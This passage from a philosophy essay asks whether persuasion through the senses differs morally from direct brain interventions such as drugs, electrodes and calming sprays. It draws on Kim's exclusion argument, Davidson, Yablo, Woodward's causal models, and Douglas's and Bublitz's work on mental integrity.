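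Heinrichs offers two test cases closer to the dispute about minds. In the first, Otto, a character invented by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, has a poor memory and relies on a notebook. Heinrichs asks whether taking the notebook would be on a par with destroying the part of Otto's brain that still lets him remember to use it. Surely it would not, but a defender of parity can explain this by the effects, since a thief can return a notebook. The second case is harder to explain that way. A meddler interrupts a woman doing sums on paper, either by covering the paper or by using magnetic pulses to disrupt the part of her brain that calculates. Both methods stop the sum, and we can suppose that both effects last a minute and do no other harm.

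If the pulses still seem worse, that is some evidence for a principled line, but it doesn't identify the line. Perhaps the pulses seem worse only because they pass through the woman's skull, in which case the objection is about interfering with her body and has little to do with her mind.

### The continuum version

Another argument for step 3 uses intermediate cases. Talking therapy, neurofeedback, antidepressants and deep brain stimulation seem to form a series without a sharp break. Some treatments also fall between therapy and medication. Researchers have given patients the drug D-cycloserine, hoping to help them learn more from therapy for their fears, and have given others MDMA during therapy for trauma. A defender might argue that if no treatment differs in kind from its neighbour, the treatments at the two ends do not differ in kind either.

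This is the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, and anyone who keeps applying that rule will end up calling a single grain a heap. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but almost all reject the conclusion. A vague border leaves some cases unclear, but it doesn't affect the clear ones. Noon is day even though no particular second separates day from night.

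Combined treatments are especially weak evidence that their ingredients are alike, since different kinds of things, such as gin and tonic, can be mixed in any proportion.

The series also has to be ordered by some feature that the treatments have to different degrees. Focquaert and Schermer rank treatments by how much effort they require from the patient. Bublitz, commenting on their work, points out that a doctor can adjust deep brain stimulation or switch it off within minutes, while nobody can undo the effects of psychotherapy. If we ranked treatments by how quickly someone could stop them, brain stimulation would move towards the mild end, at least if we ignored the surgery to implant the electrodes. Whichever feature we use, the treatments at opposite ends differ a good deal in it. So a defender who appeals to a continuum has already admitted that there is such a feature, although she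 can still deny that it matters.

The vague border is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a legal rule. A patient can accept that a case is unclear, but a court has to decide it, and people need to know in advance what the law forbids. Lawmakers often deal with vagueness by picking an exact point. In England, shops may sell alcohol to someone on her eighteenth birthday but not the day before, though she is hardly more mature a day later. The exact day is arbitrary, but there are good reasons to set the limit somewhere in the late teens.

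That solution works partly because age is easy to check. A court would find it much harder to measure how much a patient had contributed to her own recovery. Bodies are easier to protect than minds for a similar reason. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, argue for a legal right over the mind analogous to the one people already have over their bodies. English law can hold someone liable for touching another person without consent, and it is usually obvious whether one person touched another, but the mind has no physical boundary like the skin to show when someone has interfered with it.

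Greely and his co-authors raise a related difficulty about cheating. They observe that any good set of rules banning the newer enhancements would have to distinguish them from the ones people already allow, such as private tutors and double espressos. Caffeine acts chemically on the brain, so giving someone coffee is a direct intervention, and even a rule that perfectly separated persuasion from direct intervention would group coffee with the drugs.

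Bublitz deals with vagueness by not ranking influences by how direct they are. On his test, an influence either comes through the outward senses or it doesn't. A court could often apply this test without measuring anyone's effort. But a sharp rule can misclassify cases when judged by its own purpose. For example, an age limit of eighteen meant to exclude people with poor judgment also excludes a sensible seventeen-year-old.

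### Permitting the drug or condemning the conversation

Even if none of these objections works and persuasion and direct intervention are morally alike, that doesn't tell us whether drugs and electrodes are acceptable. Levy, as Danaher describes him, uses parity to make people more receptive to interventions inside the brain. Someone else could argue that stimulating people's brains without their consent is wrong, that advertising does not differ in kind, and that advertisers therefore wrong us too.

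A similar reversal has occurred in the debate about free will. Derk Pereboom imagines four versions of Professor Plum, who commits a murder. In one, neuroscientists manipulate his brain states as he goes about his life. In another, they programmed him at the start of it, and in a third, his community trained him rigorously from childhood. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. According to a summary by IEET, a technology ethics institute, Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists manipulate him, that no relevant difference separates that case from the others, and that the ordinary Plum therefore isn't responsible either. Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He starts with the ordinary Plum, who is not clearly free of responsibility, and concludes the same about the Plum whom the neuroscientists manipulate.

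Philosophers call McKenna's reply hard-line because he accepts that the cases are alike and disputes the verdict on the manipulated man. A soft-line reply identifies a relevant difference between the cases. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defends one, arguing that direct manipulation threatens a person's ability to act intentionally at all, as well as his freedom. Pereboom and McKenna agree that the cases should get the same verdict, but this doesn't settle what the verdict should be.

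Douglas's *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation* presents the same choice by comparing a calming drug that prisoners inhale with a calming paint colour on their walls. If nobody can explain why the drug is a worse interference with prisoners' minds, Douglas sees three options: accept that the drug's mental effects are not seriously objectionable, object to the paint as well, or insist on a difference that nobody can explain. He finds all three awkward and does not choose. Objecting to the paint would cast suspicion on many nudges (small changes to people's surroundings that influence their choices), which most people think are harmless.

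By the time of *Protecting Minds*, Douglas was prepared to condemn some influences that work through the senses. He argues that people have a right against mental interference, which drugs and electrodes can infringe when someone uses them without consent. He thinks subliminal images and loot boxes (packages of random prizes in some computer games) can infringe it too. He reaches this view by proposing a feature that some indirect influences share with direct ones, so he doesn't have to condemn ordinary conversation as well.

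Which way someone should run the argument depends on which of her starting judgements she is surest of. A general condemnation of persuasion is hard to take seriously, not least because anyone who argued for it would be trying to persuade us. But many people are also sure that a car dealer may use honest reasons to talk a customer into buying a car, and that it would be wrong to slip him a harmless drug that made him want it. Someone who is confident of both judgements has a reason to reject step 3 instead of revising either of them. Her reason is not conclusive, because the drug also differs from honest persuasion in being secret and entering the customer's body. She would have to remove those differences from the example and see whether her judgement changed.

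### The demand for a feature

Anyone who treats persuasion and direct intervention differently should still be able to name the feature that separates them, which is roughly what Levy's parity principle requires. Bublitz lists several features that people have proposed: that new technologies are artificial, change the brain instead of the mind, are more direct, and make people less authentic. Step 2 of the argument rules out the idea that only some influences change the brain. It does not address the worry about authenticity, and it leaves open whether someone can define "direct" better.

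Because any two treatments differ in countless ways, Douglas also suggests that the moral importance of a proposed difference must be plausible on independent grounds. For example, someone might be able to explain why the difference should matter, or it might make sense of our judgements about other cases. Consent meets this standard in the case of the stolen car, since it also helps to explain what is wrong with trespass and assault.

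A critic who can't yet name what distinguishes two interventions may still be right that something does. People recognise their friends' faces without being able to say how, and Douglas allows that someone might rely on the bare intuition that two interventions differ. That intuition might be enough for a person deciding which treatment to have, but it is a poor basis for a law that would send other people to prison.

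## Whether reasons can be causes in their own right

One obvious way to distinguish persuasion from direct intervention is that persuasion works by giving people reasons. This can be right only if reasons help cause what people believe and do. A well-known argument in the philosophy of mind seems to show that they don't, and it is the strongest metaphysical support for the argument from physical mediation.

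Suppose Ana is waiting on a platform when the departure board changes to "The train is cancelled". She believes it and walks to the bus stop. She would have believed the same thing if a loudspeaker had announced it or a friend had signed it to her, in any language she knows. Light, sound and moving hands have little in common physically, so she seems to have responded to what the message meant.

A neuroscientist could in principle explain Ana's walk without mentioning meaning. Light from the board reached her retinas and set off activity in her visual cortex, which led to further activity, until motor neurons made her legs move. If each stage was sufficient for the next, there seems to have been nothing left for the meaning of the message to cause, and the board acted on Ana's neurons much as an electrode might have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) borrows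 Fred Dretske's example of a soprano who shatters a glass with a high note. Her words may mean something, but the glass breaks because of the sound, and the worry is that brains likewise respond only to the physical properties of a message.

### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave this worry its most influential form. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, directs the argument at non-reductive physicalists, who accept the first two of the claims below. He argues that they cannot accept all five:

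1. Irreducibility: believing that the train is cancelled is not the same property as any physical property.
2. Supervenience: Ana has the belief because of some physical state she is in, and anyone in that state would have it too.
3. Causal closure: if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time.
4. Exclusion: no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot.
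5. Mental causation: mental events sometimes cause other events.

To see the conflict, suppose that Ana's belief causes her intention to catch the bus. By supervenience, the intention depends on a brain state, and Kim holds that the belief can cause the intention only by causing that brain state. But the belief depends on an earlier brain state, which is sufficient for the belief. So the earlier brain state also seems to be a cause of the later one.

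The later brain state now has two causes, the belief and the earlier brain state, and by irreducibility they are distinct. The case differs from the firing squad because either soldier could have fired without the other, whereas Ana could not have been in that brain state without having the belief. Exclusion therefore requires rejecting one of the two causes, and Kim uses closure to keep the physical one. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, point out that this version doesn't need closure, since the other premises already produce the contradiction. Either way, the belief causes neither the later brain state nor the intention.

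The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sorts philosophers by the premise they reject. Epiphenomenalists reject mental causation, holding that physical events cause mental events but mental events cause nothing. Dualists who believe in interaction reject closure, reductionists reject irreducibility, and compatibilists reject exclusion.

Kim was not arguing that beliefs have no effects. He thought that conclusion would threaten both agency and knowledge, because acting on a decision, perceiving, remembering and reasoning all involve mental causes or effects. According to Mendola (2022), in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, Kim concluded that if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical ones. Kim thought that beliefs could be reduced in this way, though he had doubts about the felt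 quality of experience. So he could agree that Ana walked to the bus stop because she believed her train wasn't coming. Anyone who uses his argument to show that the content of a message has no effect must also assume that beliefs cannot be reduced, which he rejected.

### One event or two

Donald Davidson defended the idea that reasons are causes long before Kim's book, in a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time thought that giving someone's reason for an action only redescribes the action so that it makes sense. Davidson objected that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Ana has a good reason to leave the platform, because no train is coming, but she may also want to avoid a former colleague who has just spotted her. Both reasons make sense of her leaving. If she leaves because no train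 is coming, Davidson holds that this is true because her belief about the train causes her to leave.

Some of his opponents replied that causes require laws, and that no strict law connects beliefs with walks to bus stops. Davidson agreed that there is no such law but denied that it matters. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law relating events on page 5 to events on page 13. Some law must cover the two events, but it might describe them in different terms. Likewise, the law covering a belief and an action might describe them in neurological or chemical terms.

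In a later essay, "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson concluded that a mental event with physical causes or effects is itself a physical event. If he is right, then when Ana came to believe that the train was cancelled, only one event occurred, which we can describe either as a change of belief or as a change in her brain. There was therefore no separate physical cause to exclude the mental one. Kim, however, takes an event to be an object's having a property at a time, so events involving different properties are different events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that the exclusion argument depends on an unstated assumption of this kind and begs the question, because that assumption could by itself imply that non-reductive physicalism is false.

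Even if only one event occurred, we can still ask which of its properties produced the effect. The soprano's singing, also a single event, shattered the glass because of its acoustic properties, not its meaning. Critics asked whether the event in Ana's brain made her walk because it was a belief about a train, or only because of its electrical and chemical properties. Davidson refused to answer because he thought that events cause other events, but not "in virtue of" anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, the critics might as well have asked whether an effect was due to the cause's being described in English or in German. This is hard to accept, because pitch and meaning plainly do not contribute equally to breaking the glass. Davidson gives good grounds for thinking that reasons are causes, but a defender of persuasion also needs their content to make a difference,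 since a message that changed Ana's mind purely by being loud would be more like a slap than an argument.

### How specific a cause should be

Stephen Yablo proposed a way for content to make a difference in 1992. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and only red things. When someone shows her a scarlet target, she pecks. We could say that she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet. Yablo thinks the first explanation is at least better, and perhaps the only true one, since Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target as well.

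In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo states the principle behind this judgement. A cause should be proportional to its effect, so it should be enough to produce the effect without including anything the effect didn't need. To make this precise, he says that one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. The target's redness screens off its scarletness, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet.

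Ana's belief is related to her brain state in much the same way. Her exact brain state includes details that depended on her reading the news rather than hearing it. If she had heard it, those details would have been different, but she would still have believed that the train was cancelled and gone to the bus stop. The belief therefore screens off the exact brain state and is the more proportional cause of her going there. The exact brain state might be the more proportional cause of something narrower, such as how far she bent her left knee at the third step.

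This also suggests what is wrong with the exclusion premise. A target can't be scarlet without being red, and nobody concludes that its redness had no effect on the pecking just because its being scarlet was sufficient. Yablo holds that a mental state is, in a special sense, part of the physical state that accompanies it, as being red is part of being scarlet, and that wholes and their parts do not compete as causes.

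Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with colours. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that, on two common accounts of the mental, mental and physical properties are not related as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* adds that different shades of one colour, such as scarlet and crimson, have to be incompatible, and that the physical states underlying a mental state don't meet this condition. *Disproportional mental causation* (Tiehen 2011) argues that mental states can be causes even when they are not proportional to their effects. For example, a scanner might beep only for the precise pattern of firing in Ana's brain when she reads the board. It seems natural to say that her belief set off the scanner, although she could have had the same belief without a beep.

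These objections raise problems for Yablo's theory of what mental states are and for his strict rule about which causes count. They do not affect the observation that Ana would have behaved differently if the news had been different, but not if the same news had reached her in another way.

### Changing the news and changing the current

James Woodward's theory of causation starts from observations of that sort. It builds on the idea that, roughly, if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). A falling barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one on, so the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Woodward (2008) applies this approach to the exclusion argument in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*.

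An intervention, in Woodward's sense, changes one variable from outside and overrides that variable's usual causes. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, with other relevant variables held fixed. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) explains how to write such claims as a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each.

A model for Ana needs only three variables. Let *N* be 1 if the news that reaches her is that the train is cancelled, and 0 if it isn't. Let *B* be 1 if she believes that the train is cancelled, and 0 if she doesn't. Now imagine an electrode that can give her this belief and, while the current flows, keep it in place whatever she sees or hears. Let *E* be 1 if the right current is flowing at the right point in her brain, and 0 otherwise. The equation for her belief is then

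*B* := *N* ∨ *E*,

where the symbol ∨ means "or", so that *B* is 1 if either *N* or *E* is 1.

On an ordinary morning there is no electrode, so *E* is 0. Correcting the board changes *N* from 1 to 0, which changes *B* from 1 to 0, so the news causes the belief. If the board shows the train running but the current is on, changing *E* from 1 to 0 changes *B*. While the current stays on, changing *N* does not change *B*. The equation has no variable for whether the news arrives as light or sound, because changing only that would not change what Ana believes.

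| What would have happened if... | Ana learns from the board | The electrode gives her the belief |
|---|---|---|
| the physical signal had been different? | She would still have believed it if the same news had come by loudspeaker or in sign language. | She would not have believed it if the current had been too weak or in the wrong place. |
| the board had shown the train running? | She would not have believed it was cancelled. | She would have believed it was cancelled anyway. |

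The soprano's glass resembles the electrode case. The glass would still have broken if the soprano had sung different words at the same pitch and volume, but it probably wouldn't have if she had sung the same words an octave lower. Ana's case depends on the meaning of the announcement rather than its sound, although she would have missed an announcement that was too quiet and wouldn't have understood one in a language she doesn't know.

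The meaning of a word raises a further difficulty because it depends on history and convention outside anyone's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares thinkers with a vending machine, which responds to a coin's shape and weight, not to whether a mint made it. If everyone else had agreed overnight to use "cancelled" to mean "on time", and nobody had told Ana, she would still have gone to the bus stop. So the message as she understands it controls her belief. Her understanding depends on what she has learned, and no doubt on the state of her brain, but the electrode doesn't use that understanding.

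Yablo thinks facts outside the head can sometimes be part of the best explanation of what someone does. He cites Timothy Williamson's example of someone who keeps digging because she knows a mine contains gold. If her belief were true but inferred from a mistake about where the gold was, she might discover the mistake and stop. Similarly, Ana is more likely to stay at the bus stop if she knows her train isn't coming than if she has guessed it correctly from a misprinted timetable.

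The difference in the table also doesn't quite match the difference between senses and electrodes, because an engineer could connect the electrode to the railway's computer so that the current flowed only when the train was cancelled. Ana's belief would then depend on whether the train was running, though her understanding of a message would still play no part. A causal model cannot show whether either kind of dependence has moral weight.

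Opponents of Woodward's approach, such as Michael Baumgartner, object that it fails to show that beliefs cause behaviour. To test whether Ana's belief makes her walk, it seems that we should change the belief while holding her brain state fixed, but supervenience makes that impossible. The usual reply is that this test is unfair, like checking whether a target's redness matters by making it stop being red while keeping it scarlet. Weslake includes a rule against such tests in the theory, allowing variables into the same model only if we can set them independently. A belief and the brain state that guarantees it then belong in separate models, and both can cause the walk. He concludes that the best version of the theory entails that the exclusion principle is false, but that its reply to one form of the exclusion argument reveals a weakness in the theory.

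### Dependence and production

Kim answers that replies of this kind rely on too weak a notion of causation. He grants that effects may depend on mental states, but says that causation as "effective production" is in many ways stronger than this dependence. If Ana had not had her belief, she would not have walked to the bus stop. According to Kim, this could be true only because the brain state underlying the belief would also have been missing. On his account, the brain state produced her walk, and the belief is wrongly credited with it.

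Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes two things people mean by causation, dependence and production. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and one event produces another if it helps bring it about. The dispute then becomes whether agency requires production or dependence is enough.

One attempt to prove that beliefs cause nothing in their own right is to imagine Ana's brain event with all its physical features but without the belief. She would apparently still walk. In an exchange with Louise Antony described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernie LePore and Barry Loewer replied that the same test makes the brain's physical features seem irrelevant too, because Ana would still have walked if she had had the belief with different neural details. Antony objected that Davidson, at least, cannot say this, since he denies that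 there are strict laws to settle what a belief would have caused in a different physical setting. Her objection is a good one against Davidson, but people plainly keep acting on the same beliefs despite a lot of variation in their brains.

Thomas Kroedel argues that dependence is sufficient for causation, and that non-reductive physicalists can therefore easily show that mental events have physical effects. He admits that his principle also implies that there are some odd higher-level causes, which he treats as real but as explaining very little.

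Russo (2016), in *Kim's dilemma*, questions whether mental causation was ever productive, citing double prevention, in which one event stops another from blocking a third. In a muscle fibre, for example, a nerve signal releases calcium, which shifts a protein that was keeping the fibre's filaments from gripping one another. The energy for the contraction was already there, so the signal removes an obstacle rather than supplying the push. If agency required an unbroken chain of pushes from decision to movement, nobody could raise an arm. Kim could loosen his notion of production to include nerve signals, but the more he loosens it, the harder it becomes to justify excluding beliefs.

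The exclusion argument may also prove too much. It threatens the causal power of any property that different physical arrangements can share, including most of the properties that biologists and geologists study. A neuron's firing depends on the movements of a vast number of ions, which could have moved slightly differently without affecting whether it fired. If Ana's belief causes nothing because her neurons cause everything we attribute to it, then perhaps her neurons cause nothing because the ions cause everything we attribute to them. Kim resisted this conclusion, arguing that a whole neuron can have causal powers that none of its parts has. If he was wrong, the argument can't support the claim that persuasion is really just a way of pushing neurons, because pushing neurons would not be a real cause either.

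Philosophers have not settled whether a cause must produce its effect, or whether a difference in properties always makes a difference in events. *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* (Raatikainen, 2018) argues that the exclusion argument and its premises fit poorly with any systematic theory of causation. This is a serious objection, but Kim's supporters can reply that our theories of causation are still poor and that the idea of one thing producing another is clearer than any of them.

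### What an exclusionist would have to say

The contrast between the board and the electrode does not depend on how this dispute ends. Both processes are physical, from the lit screen or the battery to Ana's legs. But with the board, whether she forms the belief depends on the message's content as she understands it, and with the electrode, it depends on the current and its position. An engineer could discover this without knowing any philosophy of mind, by changing the message and adjusting the current.

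Someone who still accepts the exclusion argument therefore has to accept the table and interpret it differently. A reductionist like Kim can easily do this by saying that Ana's belief is a physical state that causes her to walk, and that reading the board and receiving the current differ in the physical conditions that control whether she gets into that state. This doesn't support step 3 of the argument from physical mediation.

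An epiphenomenalist has to say that Ana's belief caused nothing, and that the board, the loudspeaker and the friend's hands all led to brain states that happen to have similar effects. The epiphenomenalist then needs a way to pick out those brain states, because they are what the three routes have in common. The obvious way is to describe them as the states in which Ana believes that the train is cancelled. They could be given a neurological name instead, but they would still depend on the news when Ana reads the board and on the current when the electrode is on.

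To get from there to step 3, she would have to add that only what produces a change of mind counts, not what the change depends on. Nothing in the exclusion argument supports that addition. She would also have to apply her view to herself and say that believing the argument's premises played no part in causing her to accept its conclusion.

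## Drawing the line at the senses

The departure board changed Ana's mind through her eyes, while the electrode bypassed her senses. The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel propose drawing the line there. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, quotes their 2014 definition, which they called tentative. Under that definition, indirect interventions are stimuli that a person sees, hears, smells or feels, and they "pass through the mind", where psychological mechanisms process them. Direct interventions reach the brain by some other route. In his 2015 comment on Focquaert and Schermer, Bublitz left out the part about the mind and defined indirect interventions as stimuli that people perceive with their outward senses.

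Douglas and Forsberg list some of the cases that worried Bublitz and Merkel. A restaurant spikes its drinks with a substance that increases appetite, someone secretly uses an implanted electrode to alter another person's brain activity, and an online store shows its customers subliminal images. The drink and the electrode are direct interventions, while the images are indirect. Bublitz and Merkel object to all three, so they don't think an influence is acceptable just because it comes through the senses.

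A physiologist could apply the definition without having a view on what minds are, because signals from the eye travel along the optic nerve and a drug travels in the blood. Bublitz and Merkel add that direct interventions follow the laws of nature while indirect ones involve psychological laws. This sounds like dualism, but a physicalist can treat a psychological law, such as people's tendency to trust their friends, as a rough summary of what complicated physical systems do.

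The definition also doesn't allow for degrees. Focquaert and Schermer put neurofeedback somewhere between talk therapy and brain stimulation, but on Bublitz's definition it is indirect, because the patient watches a display and the equipment only records her brain activity. One act can still involve both direct and indirect influence. A glass of whisky, for example, influences the drinker indirectly through the pleasure of its taste and directly when the alcohol reaches her brain through the bloodstream.

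Bublitz rules out degrees of directness because he thinks "more direct" has no sensible meaning. He imagines one person watching psychedelic patterns on a large screen and another taking a drug that causes the same visions for just as long, without side effects. If "direct" meant having a short or quick chain of causes, the screen would be more direct than the drug, so the word has to refer to the route an influence takes, not the number of steps along it.

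Since the two people have the same visions, nobody can object to the drug because of what it makes people see. But the example doesn't show that the route matters morally, partly because both could have chosen their experience. Suppose instead that the host of a party either projects the patterns on a wall or puts the drug in the punch without telling anyone. Spiking the punch seems much worse, probably in part because a guest can leave the room but can't get away from the drug once she has drunk it. Bublitz cares about the route for a similar reason, which is control.

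There is also a parallel with bodies. Douglas and Forsberg say that making someone retch by telling her a disgusting story does not infringe her right to bodily integrity, but that spiking her drink to make her retch would. If they are right, the route matters for effects on the stomach, and it would not be strange if it mattered for effects on the mind too.

### Hard cases

Bublitz's definition easily sorts books, conversations, pills and electrodes. It has more trouble when the senses are involved in an unusual way.

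Bublitz and Merkel count stimuli that people perceive without awareness as indirect influences, which includes subliminal images that appear too briefly to notice. Yet a customer can't question an image she doesn't know she has seen, so her position is much like that of someone whose drink contains a drug. Bublitz responds by dividing indirect influences into those that people notice and those they don't, and says that people have more control over the ones they notice. That is sensible, but he then needs a second line for cases that the line between direct and indirect influence puts on the wrong side.

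In 2016 a man sent a flashing image to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, and it triggered a seizure. A Texas grand jury later indicted the man for assault with a deadly weapon. Bublitz's shorter definition is easier to apply than the 2014 one, but it classes the image as an indirect influence, like a conversation, because it reached Eichenwald through his eyes. The 2014 definition gives no clear answer. The light came through the senses, so it wasn't a direct intervention, but the seizure didn't depend on what the image meant, and the light hardly passed "through the mind". Douglas notes that Bublitz and Merkel never committed themselves to the view that perception is enough to make an intervention indirect.

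Researchers have given people the hormone oxytocin as a nasal spray in the hope of making them more trusting, with mixed results. The hormone enters through a sense organ, but its intended effect doesn't depend on people smelling it, and Bublitz and Merkel give secretly spraying someone with oxytocin as an example of a direct intervention. A bakery that lets the smell of bread drift into the street also influences people through the nose, but indirectly. The distinction must therefore depend on whether the influence works through perception, rather than on which part of the body it enters.

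This reading also gives the right answer for cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses and pass them to the auditory nerve through electrodes in the inner ear. A woman who listens through an implant plainly hears what people say, so their speech counts as an indirect influence on her. If speech had to go through a working ear to be indirect, everything anyone said to her would be a direct intervention in her brain, and a law on Bublitz's model would forbid people to argue with her without her consent.

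It is harder to say when an implant no longer counts as a kind of ear. Surgeons give brainstem implants to some deaf people whose auditory nerves don't work. An engineer might go further and send sentences to someone's auditory cortex when nobody in the room is speaking.

*The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of convincing someone that the Earth is flat. She could hear a person argue for it, she could hear the same words because equipment is stimulating her auditory cortex, or the equipment could make her believe it without her ever considering the idea. The paper argues that only the third method takes away her chance to assess the claim. Bublitz's line separates the first method from the other two, because only ordinary speech comes through her outward senses.

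Researchers have already built crude devices for sending messages this way. In one experiment that Zohny and colleagues describe, magnetic pulses to the back of the brain made people see flashes of light, which stood for words such as "hola" and "ciao". In another, two senders used flashes to tell a third player whether to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris. The senders sometimes sent false signals, so the receiver had to decide whether to believe them, just as she would have if they had spoken to her. Zohny and colleagues conclude that bypassing the senses makes no moral difference in itself.

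Bublitz could reply that the receiver perceives the message, since she sees the flashes, and so the influence is indirect. This reply would undermine his example, because the person who takes the psychedelic drug also sees patterns. If having a visual experience is enough, the drug is as indirect as the screen. To count the message as indirect but the drug as direct, he would need to appeal to something else, such as the receiver's ability to understand and doubt the message. It is reasonable to care about that ability, but it isn't a fact about the outward senses.

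Bublitz might do better to accept that sending a sentence to someone's auditory cortex is a direct intervention. Most people would probably think that a stranger who did this without permission had done something worse than shouting through a window, if only because the victim couldn't block out the sentence by covering her ears. If she had agreed to receive messages, Bublitz's rule would not prohibit them, because it covers only nonconsensual direct interventions.

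### The spray and the green walls

Douglas's 2018 chapter on changing people's motives without their consent poses a more serious challenge to Bublitz. Douglas grants that some influences work through perception and others don't, but he doubts that this difference explains why some of them seem worse.

Many cases of drugging people without consent are wrong for reasons that have little to do with the mind. A barista who secretly puts a hunger-suppressing drug in a dieting customer's coffee deceives him, and a drug that calms prisoners might also make them depressed. Douglas therefore constructs a case called Calming Spray, which involves no secrecy or danger. A prison superintendent, worried about violence, announces that she will release a spray into the corridors. The prisoners can see the spray but not smell it. It acts on a region of the brain to reduce extreme aggressive impulses, with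 no other significant mental effects and no known health risk. Violence falls as expected. Douglas thinks most people will still find this objectionable.

One explanation for the objection to Calming Spray is that the superintendent has put a chemical into people's bodies without their consent. To test this, Douglas describes Antiviral Spray, in which a different superintendent faces an outbreak of a respiratory disease. Her spray makes infected prisoners less likely to infect others but doesn't relieve their own symptoms. It enters the body in the same way as Calming Spray, stays there about as long, and prevents about as much harm, but it doesn't affect the mind. Douglas suspects that most people will object to it less. If so, part of the objection to Calming Spray must concern what it does to prisoners' minds.

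In the last case, Calming Walls, the superintendent announces that she will paint the corridors a soothing green. Seeing the colour reduces aggression as much as the spray would, and for as long. Some real prisons have painted cells pink in the hope of calming the people in them, though there is little evidence that it works. Douglas finds Calming Walls innocuous and addresses his argument only to readers who agree.

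| | Does a substance enter the body? | Does it reduce aggression? | Does it work through perception? | How it seems to Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calming Spray | Yes | Yes | No | Objectionable |
| Antiviral Spray | Yes | No | No | Less objectionable |
| Calming Walls | No | Yes | Yes | Innocuous |

The two sprays intrude on the body in the same way but differ in their mental effect. Calming Walls has the same mental effect as Calming Spray, but the superintendent produces it by a different means. Anyone who shares Douglas's reactions therefore has to explain why Calming Spray is a worse way of affecting a mind, and the explanation cannot be that it enters the body.

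### Attempts to explain the difference

One way to draw the line is by what people are entitled to control. Bublitz and Merkel observe that people may paint their houses and design their shops as they like, even though this changes the minds of visitors, but they normally have no legally protected interest in spraying others with oxytocin. Similarly, a prison superintendent seems entitled to choose the colour of the walls but not to alter the chemistry of prisoners' brains.

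Douglas asks why prisoners' brain chemistry is outside her proper sphere of influence. If the reason is that their brains belong to their bodies, and their bodies are their own, then this is the bodily objection again. If the reason concerns their minds, it can't be that she may never deliberately affect what prisoners think, because she may truthfully tell a man that he will be released tomorrow. Nor can it be that she may not make prisoners less aggressive, because she may offer them classes that do this. So there must be something wrong with the way the spray affects the mind. But then it would presumably be wrong for anyone to affect minds that way, and whatever makes it wrong would explain the case without mentioning spheres of influence.

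Bublitz and Merkel could also say that the paint and the spray interfere with minds equally, but that someone who paints her own walls is exercising a freedom that counts in her favour. That would explain why the paint is more acceptable without claiming that the spray is worse for the mind. This explanation works well for a homeowner, but a prison superintendent chooses paint as a public official and has no comparable personal stake in the colour of the corridors.

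The most common objection to interventions like the spray is that they change people's motives without engaging their reason. Douglas replies that the walls do this too, because a green wall doesn't give anyone a reason to be calm, though by 2026 he had made insensitivity to reasons central to his own theory. The remaining difference, which Bublitz emphasises, is that the walls work through perception and the spray doesn't. Douglas considers this the most promising candidate and looks for a reason it should matter.

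Perhaps the line matters because influences that work through perception are more transparent. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges partly because people can watch for them. A cafeteria customer, for example, can see that the staff have put the healthy food at eye level. But the prisoners can see the spray as well, and the superintendent has told them about it. They can't observe how it affects their brains, but they can't observe how the green paint calms them either, because that process is unconscious once they have noticed the colour. Douglas concludes that the walls are barely easier to monitor than the spray.

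Or perhaps people can more easily resist what they perceive. Douglas identifies three points at which a prisoner might resist the walls:

1. He might avoid seeing them, but only by an extreme measure such as keeping his eyes closed for long periods. He could avoid the spray by wearing a gas mask, and Douglas stipulates that the cost is similar.
2. He might look at the walls and refuse to believe that they are green. Hardly any philosopher thinks that people can do this, even among those who hold that we can choose some of our beliefs. It might not help anyway, since the colour could calm him whatever he believed about it.
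3. He might stop the colour from calming him. He has no direct control over that process, though he could work himself into a rage to counteract it. Douglas stipulates that this would work equally well against the spray.

The spray still seems worse to Douglas when resistance is equally difficult in both cases, so he concludes that resistibility can't explain the difference. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* reaches a similar conclusion from a different case. Someone plans to stimulate the brain of a gloomy man called Lucien while he sleeps. Lucien knows about the plan and could prevent it by locking his bedroom door, but he never gets around to it. The stimulation still seems just as wrong, because failing to lock a door isn't consent, just as an open house doesn't excuse a burglar.

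These stipulations are hard to imagine. People are used to drugs that have side effects and are hard to resist, and to paint that is harmless and easy to ignore. Someone who tries to imagine a spray with none of the usual drawbacks may still dislike it because of what she knows about real sprays. If so, the spray might seem worse only because her reaction persists when the reason for it no longer applies, and this wouldn't show that resistibility is irrelevant.

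### Three options, each with a cost

If nobody can do better, Douglas thinks that three options remain.

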